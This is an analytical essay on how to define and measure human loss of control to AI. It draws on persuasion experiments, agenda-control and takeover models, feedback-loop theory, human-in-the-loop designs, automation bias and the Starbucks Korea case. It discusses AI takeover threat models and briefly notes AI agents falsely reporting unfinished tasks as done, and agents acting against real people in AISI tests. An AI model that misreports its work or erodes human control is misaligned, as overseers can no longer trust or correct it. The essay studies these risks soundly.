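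They turned from definitions to scenarios instead. As Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) explains, they reviewed 130 works, extracted 12 concrete scenarios, and compared them by severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it has begun). They then distinguished three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience, but less than the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
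- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though not impossible.
- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, as with human extinction.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their boundaries are rough. They used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, and plotted the scenarios on arbitrary scales. They also left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain, although a gradual loss of people's influence is among the things Chin and colleagues most want to cover. But it is useful to ask how severe and persistent the loss of any goal is, and Chin and colleagues' definition has no measure of either.

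In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven analysed another established term, "meaningful human control", as it applies to autonomous systems. Chin and colleagues cite their work in support of effective human oversight where AI assists with safety-critical decisions, such as military ones. This term, too, refers to control over a machine. An officer who properly reviews everything an autonomous weapon does may control the weapon and still be losing the war. But when a goal depends on what the machine does, such oversight can be an essential part of the control loop.

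### Is a missed train a loss of control?

Chin and colleagues say that people lose control all the time, and their first example is that "people miss trains". This seems like a reason to reject the definition, because if a missed train and the end of humanity are both losses of control, nobody can tell from the term how worried to be.

It isn't clear that Chin and colleagues' formula supports the example. A commuter who catches the 8:15 on 99 mornings out of 100 has a reliable way of catching it, so *f* returns yes, and "reliably" allows for an exception on the hundredth morning. The commuter would lose control in the formula's sense if the railway cut the service so badly that there was no longer a dependable way to get to work on time. They use "loss of control" both for a single failure and for the loss of a dependable way of succeeding, and don't discuss the difference. The second meaning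 is more useful, because one bad morning is weak evidence about the next.

They do respond to the general charge of being too broad, and they accept it. They think losing some control is common and total control was always an illusion. They care about whether an entity can recover and whether a failure at a low level spreads to higher ones. A commuter who misses a train and catches the next one has recovered, but one who loses a job over it has not, or at least not yet.

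This is a good way to think about failures, but it doesn't give an emergency planner a threshold. Stix and colleagues worry that without an agreed definition people will "cry wolf" over minor events. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the Safety Report's narrow definition for a similar reason, arguing that catastrophic and existential cases should be treated differently, and with different urgency, from the rest. The narrow definition is clearly better for a law that obliges companies to report losses of control, but it is nearly useless to a firm deciding how much of its billing to hand to an agent, since the firm could fail completely without ever meeting it.

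### Degrees of control and a yes-or-no function

Chin and colleagues also say that control is not a binary state, yet *f* has only two possible values, yes and no. They partly resolve this by explaining that a yes depends on what counts as plausible and reliable, and that an entity can be in control of some goals and not others. In this sense, a delivery company loses a little control if it loses one truck to an accident, and a lot if it loses most of its trucks to an earthquake.

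But a single goal can also become less secure, and they offer no reply to this. Suppose the delivery company aims to deliver 95% of its parcels on time, and its record falls from 99.5% to 95.5%. The answer is yes throughout, although nine times as many parcels now arrive late. If the record then falls to 94.5%, the answer changes to no, although this drop is much smaller.

One can fix this by keeping the probability *p*(*g*, *s*) and having *f* compare it with a threshold *r* that the entity chooses, so that *f*(*g*, *s*) = yes when *p*(*g*, *s*) is at least *r*. The probability then shows the degree of control, and *f* shows whether it is enough. Goals that cannot be measured so precisely, such as making good art, would need a rough scale. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades loss of control over AI on such a scale, up to Level 5, at which the control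 mechanisms are fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work.

### Can anyone control a society?

A more radical objection is that social systems can't be controlled at all, in which case nobody can lose control of them to AI. The idea goes back to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw society as a set of self-maintaining systems, such as law and science, none of which can steer or determine the operations of another (*Mind the Gap!*, 2023). A parliament can cut a laboratory's budget, for example, but it can't make scientists count a failed experiment as a success.

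Steven Watson and Erik Brezovec built on this view in 2025. According to Chin and colleagues, Watson and Brezovec hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system, which then reacts in its own way, and they call control a "fantasy" that is collapsing. They recommend "attunement" instead, which means observing how a system operates and shaping its conditions rather than issuing commands. Watson takes a similar view of AI. The University of Cambridge's *Don’t worry about Generative AI. It’s just part of our cyborg-like future* describes his argument that people are co-evolving with generative AI, and that it is a mistake to see it as either a tool to command or a force to fear.

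Chin and colleagues reply that attunement is very close to what they mean by control. The delivery company watches how its drivers work, adjusts their pay and schedules, and leaves the driving to them. Chin and colleagues think the disagreement is largely about emphasis, but that the word "control" is worth keeping because people would otherwise find it hard to distinguish a government that can steer an economy towards its goals from one that can't.

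The reply succeeds against the claim that control requires command. Watson's later explanation of the theory brings the two sides closer. In *Contingency signals*, a message to a mailing list, Watson (2025) wrote that self-maintaining systems can collapse when disturbances exceed what they can compensate for, and that political orders change when the economic and technological conditions beneath them shift faster than they can reorganise. Anyone who can alter those conditions can therefore greatly affect a political order.

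The objection is still right that affecting a society is not the same as steering it. If societies reacted to every intervention in ways nobody could foresee, *f* would be no for almost every political goal, and attunement would be no more dependable than command. Whether they do has to be judged separately for each goal. Chin and colleagues cite the ozone layer, which has gradually recovered since countries noticed it was thinning and agreed to ban the chemicals responsible. Public debate online may be a harder case. Watson and Brezovec describe it as driven by algorithmic amplification and loops of emotion, and a government trying to calm it would have much less reason to expect its plan to work.

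## How can people keep setting their own goals when AI advises them?

Three of the four conditions for being in control concern goals that people have already chosen. An AI adviser could satisfy all three by helping people get what they ask for, and still greatly influence what they ask for. Whether people lose control this way depends on which of their goals change and whether they can change them back.

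### Why it pays to drop some goals

Chin and colleagues arrange goals in a hierarchy. *Operational* goals are the day-to-day steps, and people usually find out soon whether they worked. Above them are *tactical* goals, then *strategic* goals, which are long-term and rather vague, so it can take years to discover that one was a mistake. At the top are *ideals*, the values or missions that explain why a person has the other goals. For a father whose ideal is time with his family, a holiday together every year might be a strategic goal, this year's week in Greece a tactical one, and catching Saturday's flight an operational one.

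A lower goal is worth keeping only while it serves the goals above it. A tourist stuck in traffic on the way to the airport can take another road and still make the flight. If it is too late for that, a later flight would save most of the holiday, and if the destination has extreme weather, it is safer to cancel. A tourist who refuses to leave the planned route may lose the whole holiday.

People can sensibly change high-level goals too. Someone who has looked for work for a year without success may decide to retire early. So changing even a high-level goal doesn't by itself show that a person has lost control.

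### How goal setting fails

In the worst case, a person or group can't set goals at all, as when a driver dies in a crash or a parliament cannot convene. AI can cause this through an autonomous weapon or, more mundanely, through a fault that takes down the network a board needs for its meetings. Chin and colleagues also point to lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged users to take their own lives.

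More often, people keep setting goals, but ones that they can't reach or that defeat their other goals. An unemployed person who applies only for jobs far beyond their qualifications may end up destitute and unable to reach even modest goals. Chin and colleagues think AI tools can have a similar effect by giving people a false sense of how much they can get done. Their example is weak, though. AMD's AI director complained that after an update, Claude needed 80 times as many requests to produce worse results from the same human effort. That sounds like a tool getting worse after a team had come to depend on it, rather than people planning too much. Reports of "AI psychosis", in which people become delusional after long periods of talking to chatbots, are a better example.

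The remaining failure is being unable to change a goal, as with the stubborn tourist. A firm that has paid a great deal for an AI system built around certain goals may keep those goals because replacing the system would cost too much. But goals can also change too easily. Chin and colleagues call this *goal shift*, and give the example of researchers who start out wanting to publish good work and end up wanting to publish a lot. Fear can also shift goals. If the AI monitoring a tense border becomes unreliable, the government might send troops to replace it, and the neighbouring country might see that as a threat.

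### More goals within reach

AI also gives people goals they couldn't have had before. A navigation system that detects a closed road and suggests another helps the driver reset an operational goal. A small manufacturer can now put animated instructions for its products on its website, which it could never have afforded to commission. Forecasts can give an institution enough time to change its plans calmly.

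In the definition's terms, AI makes more goals plausibly attainable, and it can suggest some that a person would not have thought of. This increases the person's control. But the AI also selects which goals to suggest, so it can influence which ones the person sets. Any protection against that influence has to be weighed against losing some of the added control.

### What a feed can shift

The best evidence that an algorithm's selection can change what people want comes from an experiment on the social media platform X. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on one of two randomly assigned feeds for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered these, hid some, and added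 posts from other accounts.

About a quarter of participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Switching it on moved people's views to the right. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. A quarter of those switched to the algorithm found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with a fifth of those who stayed on the chronological feed. On an index of all the policy and news questions, the shift was small, at 0.12 standard deviations. Their party allegiance and their hostility towards the other side did not change detectably.

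Switching the algorithm off had no comparable opposite effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because users who were new to the algorithm started following more conservative activists, and people keep seeing posts from the accounts they follow after going back to the chronological feed. But the researchers couldn't rule out that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed react differently from everyone else. The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on is based on the 1,206 participants in that group, not all 4,965, and the effect seems to come mostly from Republicans and independents.

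None of this shows that the users lost control. Someone who reads new arguments and changes their priorities may still be setting their own goals. It is more worrying that the change was hard to undo. A user who regretted it could switch the algorithm off instantly but would still be following the accounts it had introduced.

### How persuasive is an AI adviser?

Unlike a feed, which can only choose what to show, a chatbot can answer objections. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Participants debated for ten minutes against either another person or GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Some opponents were given the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their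 agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had the personal details. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were then 81% higher than in an ordinary debate between two people (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Without the details, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

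*Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive with the personal details than without them (P = 0.07). The original article had concluded that the details made the difference, but it contained a calculation error. An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, also found no advantage from tailoring GPT-4's messages to the reader, although GPT-4's generic messages did persuade people. Keeping personal data away from an AI system may be a good idea for other reasons, but it probably offers little protection against persuasion.

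Newer models are much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The debaters didn't improve significantly after eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

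When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its advantage and only tied with the coached debaters. Without those limits, it answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI persuades by supplying a lot of information quickly, which is also more than most readers can check as they go. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to a charity. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise reports sizable effects on political behaviour.

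In these experiments, people had told the AI to persuade. Ordinary advice comes without that instruction, so its effect on people's goals could be much smaller or have no consistent direction. The experiments show how much someone can influence people by deciding what an adviser should recommend.

### When AI draws up the options

An adviser can also influence a decision by leaving options out, even if it never argues for any of them. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the research organisation RAND, calls this agenda control. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he warned that if AI came to shape every option people see, humans would no longer be in charge. They might not notice, he said, because they would never learn what the AI had excluded.

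In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) approached the problem through social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Their model is about *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a matter by agreeing among themselves, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would no longer be decisive without any one of its members. They propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, along with the size and make-up of the minimal ones.

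On a board of five people that decides by majority, any three can carry a vote, so there are ten minimal winning coalitions, all human. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one of the ten is still all human, and whenever the three remaining people disagree, the AI systems decide the outcome or at least hold a deciding vote. Moon and Boudreaux call this AI enfranchisement and distinguish it from human disenfranchisement, which means having fewer people in deciding roles.

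Control of the agenda is harder to spot than control of the votes. Suppose a company's board has five human members, but an AI system cuts a list of forty possible factory sites to three before they meet. Counting the votes would not reveal the AI's influence. To detect it, one has to treat the shortlisting as a decision too, and the AI makes that decision alone.

The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also fit that description, so whether AI has taken over depends on who is in the coalition. Boudreaux thinks an AI takeover of this kind would be hard to reverse, because the AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive.

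The model helps people decide what to measure, but it isn't evidence that the erosion has gone far. Boudreaux would also watch how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. But a falling override rate is ambiguous, because people would also override less often if the recommendations got better.

His threshold seems too strict as well. Newspaper editors and political parties have always narrowed people's options, and nobody could choose from a list of everything. It matters more whether people can see what the AI left out and put it back. A board that can ask for all forty sites and reinstate one has kept a good deal of control, even if it usually accepts the shortlist. With AI, the risk is that a few models draw up the shortlists for many boards and nobody asks to see the options left out.

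### Wanting only what is left

The hardest problem for Chin and colleagues' definition arises when an adviser offers a narrow choice of options. Imagine a student who loves the cello and asks an AI adviser about careers. The adviser suggests only occupations in which it predicts she will succeed, which don't include music. Over two years of friendly advice she loses interest in the cello, decides to become an accountant, and becomes one. She has set a plausible goal and reliably achieved it. The function *f* returns yes for this goal and would do so for every other goal she now has.

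Chin and colleagues partly answer this. They count it as a loss of control when someone's lower goals stop serving their higher ones, though they don't judge whether the goals themselves are good. If the student still wants a creative life above all, accountancy may well be a mistake by her own standards. But if her ideals have shifted too, her goals no longer conflict, so she hasn't lost control under their definition. They recognise that such a drift feels to the person like a genuine change of preference, but they don't change the definition to deal with it.

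Philosophers and economists have discussed this problem for decades as one of *adaptive preferences*. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster started from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox adapts his preference to what is possible without noticing. Under the test Elster proposed, a person's preferences are not autonomous if changing the available options would reverse their preference between two things. Suppose a student who can't get a place at a conservatoire comes to prefer accountancy to music. If she would go back to preferring music as soon as a place opened up, her preference for accountancy fails the test. If she had tried both and still chose accountancy, it would pass.

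The test detects when limited options have shaped a preference, but it can miss the effect of persuasion. If an adviser has argued someone into a preference, that person may keep it however the available options change. Elster treated manipulation as a separate threat to autonomy.

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Amartya Sen discussed a health survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. Sen concluded that satisfaction is a poor guide to how well off people are, and that one should look at what they are able to do and be. By the same reasoning, people's reported happiness with their AI advisers would be weak evidence of whether they are in control.

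In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum pointed out that some adaptation is healthy, as when a child gives up the wish to fly like a bird. She argued that we need a view about which options matter to tell healthy adaptation from harmful adaptation. She offered a list of central capabilities, including the ability to form one's own idea of a good life and to reflect critically on one's plans. One objection is that whoever writes the list may override what people say they want. Nussbaum answered that the list protects options without requiring anyone to use them. For example, people who have enough food can still fast, a choice that starving people don't have.

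One possible addition to the definition is endorsement on reflection, meaning that the student would still want to be an accountant if she knew how she had come to want it. This helps with persuasion, because learning that an adviser had been steering her would give her a reason to reconsider. But her endorsement means much less if she reflects with the same adviser. The other possible addition is a real range of options that she knows about and could take up. This helps with shortlists, but not if the adviser has talked her out of everything else on the list.

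The definition can already cover the second requirement because it describes control as an *ability* to set goals, and abilities include what people could do as well as what they do. Isaiah Berlin ran into the same problem with freedom. If freedom meant having no obstacles to one's desires, people could become free by getting rid of their desires. The remedy is to also count obstacles to things people might want. For control, this means that *f* has to return yes for a good range of goals a person might come to have, not only their current ones. The student was in control of becoming an accountant, but she was not in control in general if the adviser had hidden every other path until it was too late to take one.

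Deciding which goals belong in that range still takes judgement, which raises Nussbaum's difficulty again. People also need to reflect, since a wide range of goals is of little use to someone who can no longer consider them seriously. If an AI had completely shaped both a person's options and their standards for judging them, that person could not discover this by examining their own thinking. Chin and colleagues recommend writing down one's goals before using AI extensively and reviewing them from time to time without it. Boudreaux does something similar on a small scale by setting out his own ideas before he asks a model anything. Old notes aren't necessarily right, because people learn, but with them a person can notice that something has changed and ask why.

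### Leaving the high-level goals to people

For organisations, Chin and colleagues propose letting AI set low-level goals, provided that people check them before acting. For high-level goals, AI should only supply analysis, without proposing what the goals should be. They argue that an organisation finds out quickly if an operational goal was wrong but may need years to find out that a strategy was, and that organisations set strategies too rarely to give an AI many examples to learn from. They also worry that AI strategy tools favour easily measured things, such as revenue or market share, so that a firm's stated objectives could drift away from its values without any one decision being clearly wrong.

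People already set goals for many agents and let them work out the means. As Chai and Railton (2025) note in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car works out the turns. They add that humans and other natural agents also revise their end goals, and that acting is a way of learning. People who leave the acting to an AI can therefore miss lessons that would change their goals. A founder who answers customers' complaints may discover that the company is selling the wrong product. If an AI agent answers them all, the founder has more time for strategy but is less likely to learn that it needs to change.

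The advice-only rule for high-level goals protects less than it seems to. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI persuaded people by providing information, the strategy earlier research had found most effective. An AI that supplies only analysis can therefore still strongly influence a board's decisions. The rule also prevents AI from suggesting goals nobody had thought of, a benefit Chin and colleagues themselves describe. It would probably be better to let the AI propose goals, but only after the board has written down its own.

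Some life-and-death decisions are not high-level ones. When a driverless car brakes for a child, a life depends on it, but the goal is operational and nobody has to debate it. If the car brakes more reliably than people do, letting it make that decision helps everyone get what they already want. Governing is different because much of the work is deciding what to want, so being good at achieving goals is not enough.

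Many decisions fall between these two. Whether to operate on a frail 90-year-old may be a routine decision for a hospital, but for the patient it could be the most important choice left, between a chance of living longer and a few months at home. Even if an AI system could predict the outcomes better than any surgeon, the patient would still have to decide which outcome is worth having.

People could also deliberately let AI set some of their high-level goals. John Stuart Mill considered a similar case in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that people who sell themselves into slavery use their freedom to give up all further use of it. Handing over goals is less serious if people can reverse the decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) draws a similar line, treating temporary delegation as compatible with meaningful human agency as long as people can still challenge decisions and revise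 the arrangements. For example, a country could let an AI system choose its inflation target for five years and then vote on whether to continue, provided it still had economists who could do the job without AI.

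## What makes a feedback loop between people and AI work or fail?

A central bank with an inflation target measures prices, decides on an interest rate, sets it, and measures prices again. This cycle is a *control loop*, and a working one is among Chin and colleagues' four conditions for being in control. Setting a target is not enough, because wages, oil prices and bad harvests keep pushing inflation away from it, and nobody can work out all the corrections in advance.

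### Sensing, deciding and intervening

In his book *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener named the study of feedback loops after the Greek word for a steersman. He had spent part of the Second World War trying to predict the paths of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. He came to think that machines and animals steer in much the same way, by comparing the result with the goal and acting on the difference.

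W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, made the idea more exact in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In his scheme, disturbances act on an environment, and a regulator has to keep certain essential variables within acceptable limits. The regulator needs a channel for detecting each disturbance, a rule for choosing a response based on what it detects, and a channel for carrying out that response.

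Chin and colleagues call these functions sensing, decision-making and intervention. They form a loop because the next round of sensing also picks up the effects of the last intervention. A firm that sends AI-written letters and never looks at the replies has no loop, however good the letters are. Nobody can measure everything, so the goal should determine what to sense. Choosing not to intervene also counts as a decision, provided that somebody keeps watching.

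People or AI can perform any of these functions. In a supermarket, software might forecast next week's demand for milk, a manager might decide how much to buy, and an AI agent might place the order.

### What delay does to a good correction

Suppose a quantity is 10 units above its target, and each correction removes 80% of the last measured deviation. With up-to-date measurements, the deviation goes from 10 to 2 to 0.4 and is soon negligible.

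Now suppose the measurements are two steps old, and the deviation had been 10 for some time before the first correction. That correction removes 8 and leaves 2. But the next two measurements are still 10, so the controller removes 8 each time, and the deviation falls to −6 and then to −14. If *x*(*t*) is the deviation at step *t* and *k* is the share removed, then *x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k*·*x*(*t*−2).

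| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay, *k* = 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Two steps old, *k* = 0.8 | 10 | 2 | −6 | −14 | −15.6 | −10.8 | 0.4 | 12.9 | 21.5 |
| Two steps old, *k* = 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

With *k* = 0.8 and old measurements, the swings keep growing, and the next one reaches −32. Every measurement was accurate when taken, and the rule works well without the delay. With measurements two steps old, the swings die out only if *k* is below about 0.62. Smaller corrections therefore make the loop stable again, but the loop takes longer to get near the target.

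Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow reasoned that a person with badly adjusted feedback would overshoot when reaching for a pencil, then overcorrect, and end up swinging back and forth. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether such a condition existed, and he said it did, in patients with injuries to the cerebellum.

People who review AI work late can do the same. Imagine a retailer whose AI agent decides on refunds. Every Friday a manager reads a sample of its decisions from two weeks earlier, finds them too generous, and tightens the instructions. The next two samples also date from before the change, so the manager tightens the instructions twice more. By the time a sample shows the effect of the first change, the agent is refusing refunds it should grant. The manager could avoid this by reading newer samples, making smaller changes, or waiting to see the effect of one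 change before making another.

Delay also does a simpler kind of harm when actions can't be undone, because mistakes accumulate before anyone catches them. If an agent sends 20 wrong payments a day, a review two weeks later finds 280 of them. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest tests and added real-time monitoring after its agents acted against real people during cybersecurity tests.

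### Failures at each stage

Chin and colleagues describe a bus company that decides which routes to cut using data from its timetable app. Elderly passengers are less likely to use the app, so the data consistently misses many of the people who depend on a route. An AI system that forecasts demand from this data would have the same gap, and its forecasts might look so precise that nobody would check them by counting passengers at bus stops.

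AI can also damage sensing when it does the sensing itself. A facial recognition system that makes more mistakes with some groups of people gives the police worse information about those groups. Sensing can also fail when information is out of date. Chin and colleagues mention a party that relies on a months-old poll and misses the effect of a scandal. A firm would make a similar mistake if it trusted an AI agent based on last spring's tests after the supplier had replaced the underlying model.

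The bus company could have perfect data and still decide badly. Suppose an AI system cuts buses on the least-used routes. Those routes become less convenient, so fewer people use them, and at the next review the data support another cut. Each decision follows from the figures, but earlier cuts partly caused them. To notice this, the company has to ask how its own decisions will affect the next set of figures.

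Interventions can fail by coming at the wrong time or in the wrong place. A new school timetable is of little use if it starts a month after term begins. A manager might change the written refund policy but forget to change the agent's instructions. An AI agent may report that it has finished a task when it has not, so a careful user checks the result independently.

A failure at one stage often becomes a failure at the next. In 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The sensors recovered within about a minute, but by then the pilots had raised the nose so far that the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died. Having people ready to take over from a machine helps only if they can work out in time what is happening.

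### Does a good controller need a model?

Chin and colleagues say that a decision-maker needs a good model of what it is trying to affect. They support this with the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ashby published in 1970 in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*.

The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Let *S* be the state of the system, *R* the regulator's action and *Z* the outcome, which depends on both. Conant and Ashby call a regulator good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by the entropy of *Z*. (Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it grows as outcomes become more varied.) They prove that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state, so its action is a function of the state, *R* = *h*(*S*).

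The proof considers a regulator that, in the same state, sometimes takes one action and sometimes another. If the two actions lead to different outcomes, the regulator could make outcomes more predictable by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall, so it isn't one of the best regulators. If both actions lead to the same outcome, a simpler regulator could achieve it by always choosing one of them.

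John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that the theorem has little to do with models in the usual sense. The function *h* can be constant, so if one action is best in every state, a regulator that always takes it counts as a "model" of the system without distinguishing any of its states. The regulator also has direct access to the whole state, so it never has to infer or remember anything. And predictable results aren't necessarily good ones, since a heater could always keep an office at exactly 45°C.

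Wentworth repaired the theorem in steps. He first changed the regulator's objective from predictability to expected utility, so that it aims for outcomes somebody values. He then gave the regulator only some evidence *X* about the state, so its best action depends on the probability of each state given that evidence, *P*(*S* | *X*).

Finally, he separated learning from acting. The regulator receives the evidence, stores a summary of it, and only later is given one of many possible tasks. If the tasks are varied enough that any difference in the probabilities would matter for at least one of them, the summary has to contain all of *P*(*S* | *X*). Such a summary is much closer to what people mean by a model. Similarly, a taxi driver who learns the destination only after the passenger gets in needs to know the city, not just the route to the airport.

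So the original theorem doesn't support Chin and colleagues' claim, and the repaired one supports it only for controllers that face varied tasks. A thermostat doesn't need a model, but a manager who supervises an agent on many kinds of work probably does, including some idea of where the agent is reliable as well as how the business works. But the repaired theorem is about the best possible performance, so a manager with a rough model may still do well enough.

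### Three ways to put a human in the loop

A *human in the loop* is a person who must review or approve what an automated system does, or who can correct it. Lawmakers like this arrangement. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

What the person can achieve depends on when the system involves them. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues formalised this in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, for the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, using an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a computer that can put questions to an outside source and use the answers, and here the person is the source. They distinguish three setups:

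- *Trivial monitoring:* the AI reaches its result without asking the person anything. A doctor might watch as an AI system files reports on scans.
- *A single action at the end:* the AI does its work and then asks one question, and the person's answer is the result. The doctor might see the finished report and accept or reject it.
- *Involved interaction:* the AI can ask several questions along the way, and later questions can depend on earlier answers. The doctor might tell it about the patient's last operation, which changes what it looks for next.

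Mathematically, these correspond to total functions, many-one reductions and Turing reductions. With the same source, a Turing reduction can solve some problems that a many-one reduction can't, because a many-one reduction can make only one query and must return the answer unchanged.

Monitoring fails because it gives people almost nothing to do until they are urgently needed. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but not the company.

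If the AI asks a person only one question, at the end of its work, it may ask the wrong one. If it asks whether a scan shows a tumour, a doctor can correctly answer no even if the patient has a broken rib. The doctor also inherits every choice that went into the report, such as which of the patient's earlier scans to compare.

Involved interaction gives a person more chances to correct a mistake, but it takes more of their time and still depends on the AI asking when it should. It also makes it harder to establish afterwards whose contribution caused the result. Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable trade-off between attributing legal responsibility and explaining technically what the AI did. They warn that the law can scapegoat a person who had little chance of preventing a failure, and this worry seems fair after Tempe.

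### Automation bias

A person with the authority to reject an AI's answer may not use that authority. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, affects experts as well as beginners.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Expertise helped, but even the most experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

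Training may not solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no errors. The trial was small, and real advice isn't wrong half the time. But rarer errors could make people more likely to accept bad advice, because they have less reason to check a tool they have found reliable.

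People sometimes make the opposite mistake and overrule a machine that is right. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the people were better than the AI and to worsen them when the AI was better. A human check therefore doesn't always help, but it is useful where the reviewer knows something the AI doesn't or can catch a kind of error the AI tends to make.

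The design of the check also matters. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on a faulty AI when they had to think before accepting its answer, for instance by making their own decision first. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a firm that chooses its review software by staff preference could easily choose a bad one.

### Seven approvals at Starbucks Korea

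On 18 May 2026, Starbucks Korea launched a "Tank Day" promotion for a large steel tumbler called the Tank. The date is the anniversary of a 1980 pro-democracy uprising in the city of Gwangju, which the military government violently crushed. The slogan was about putting the tumbler down on the desk with a "tak", an everyday Korean word for a thump. Breen (2026) explains in *Was the Starbucks Korea 'Tank Day' fiasco caused by AI?* that the slogan recalled a notorious police lie from 1987. After the student activist Park Jong-chol died under torture, the authorities claimed that he had collapsed when an investigator struck a desk with a "tak".

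According to Bizhankook's *Approved without even opening the attachment*, the promotion had gone through four stages: the person in charge, the team leader, the head of the division and the chief executive. Seven people approved it, and nobody objected. Malay Mail (2026) reported that some of them never opened the attached design and that the company had skipped its usual legal review to save time. The marketing employees said they had asked AI for suggestions and had never thought of the anniversary.

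The seven approvers may never have had the chance to see the slogan. Inside Retail (2026) reported that the company settled the name and the date on 15 April. The marketing team added the slogan on 8 May and didn't tell the executives. The approvers did let through a Tank Day on 18 May, which was bad enough. But the slogan reveals a different fault in the process, because the team could change the promotion after its superiors had agreed to it.

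It is also unclear how much AI contributed to this. Engelland (2026), in *What a coffee tumbler tells us about responsibility in the AI era*, writes that the team used one of the AI's slogans, but Malay Mail reported that this was uncertain. Three of the five team members refused to hand over their phones, and the company could not establish whether anyone had intended the insult. Police raided the company's headquarters in August as part of their own investigation, according to Associated Press' *Police raid Starbucks' South Korean HQ over ad campaign that evoked massacre* (2026). The reviewers failed whether or not somebody planned the insult, but if somebody did, we can learn less from the case about careless use of AI.

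The seven approvals gave less protection than their number suggests, because the reviewers weren't independent. Each could assume that somebody else had looked. If they had worked independently, each with an even chance of catching a problem, all seven would have missed it less than 1% of the time. A person who signs without opening the file has no chance of catching anything in it, so adding such reviewers only makes the process look safer.

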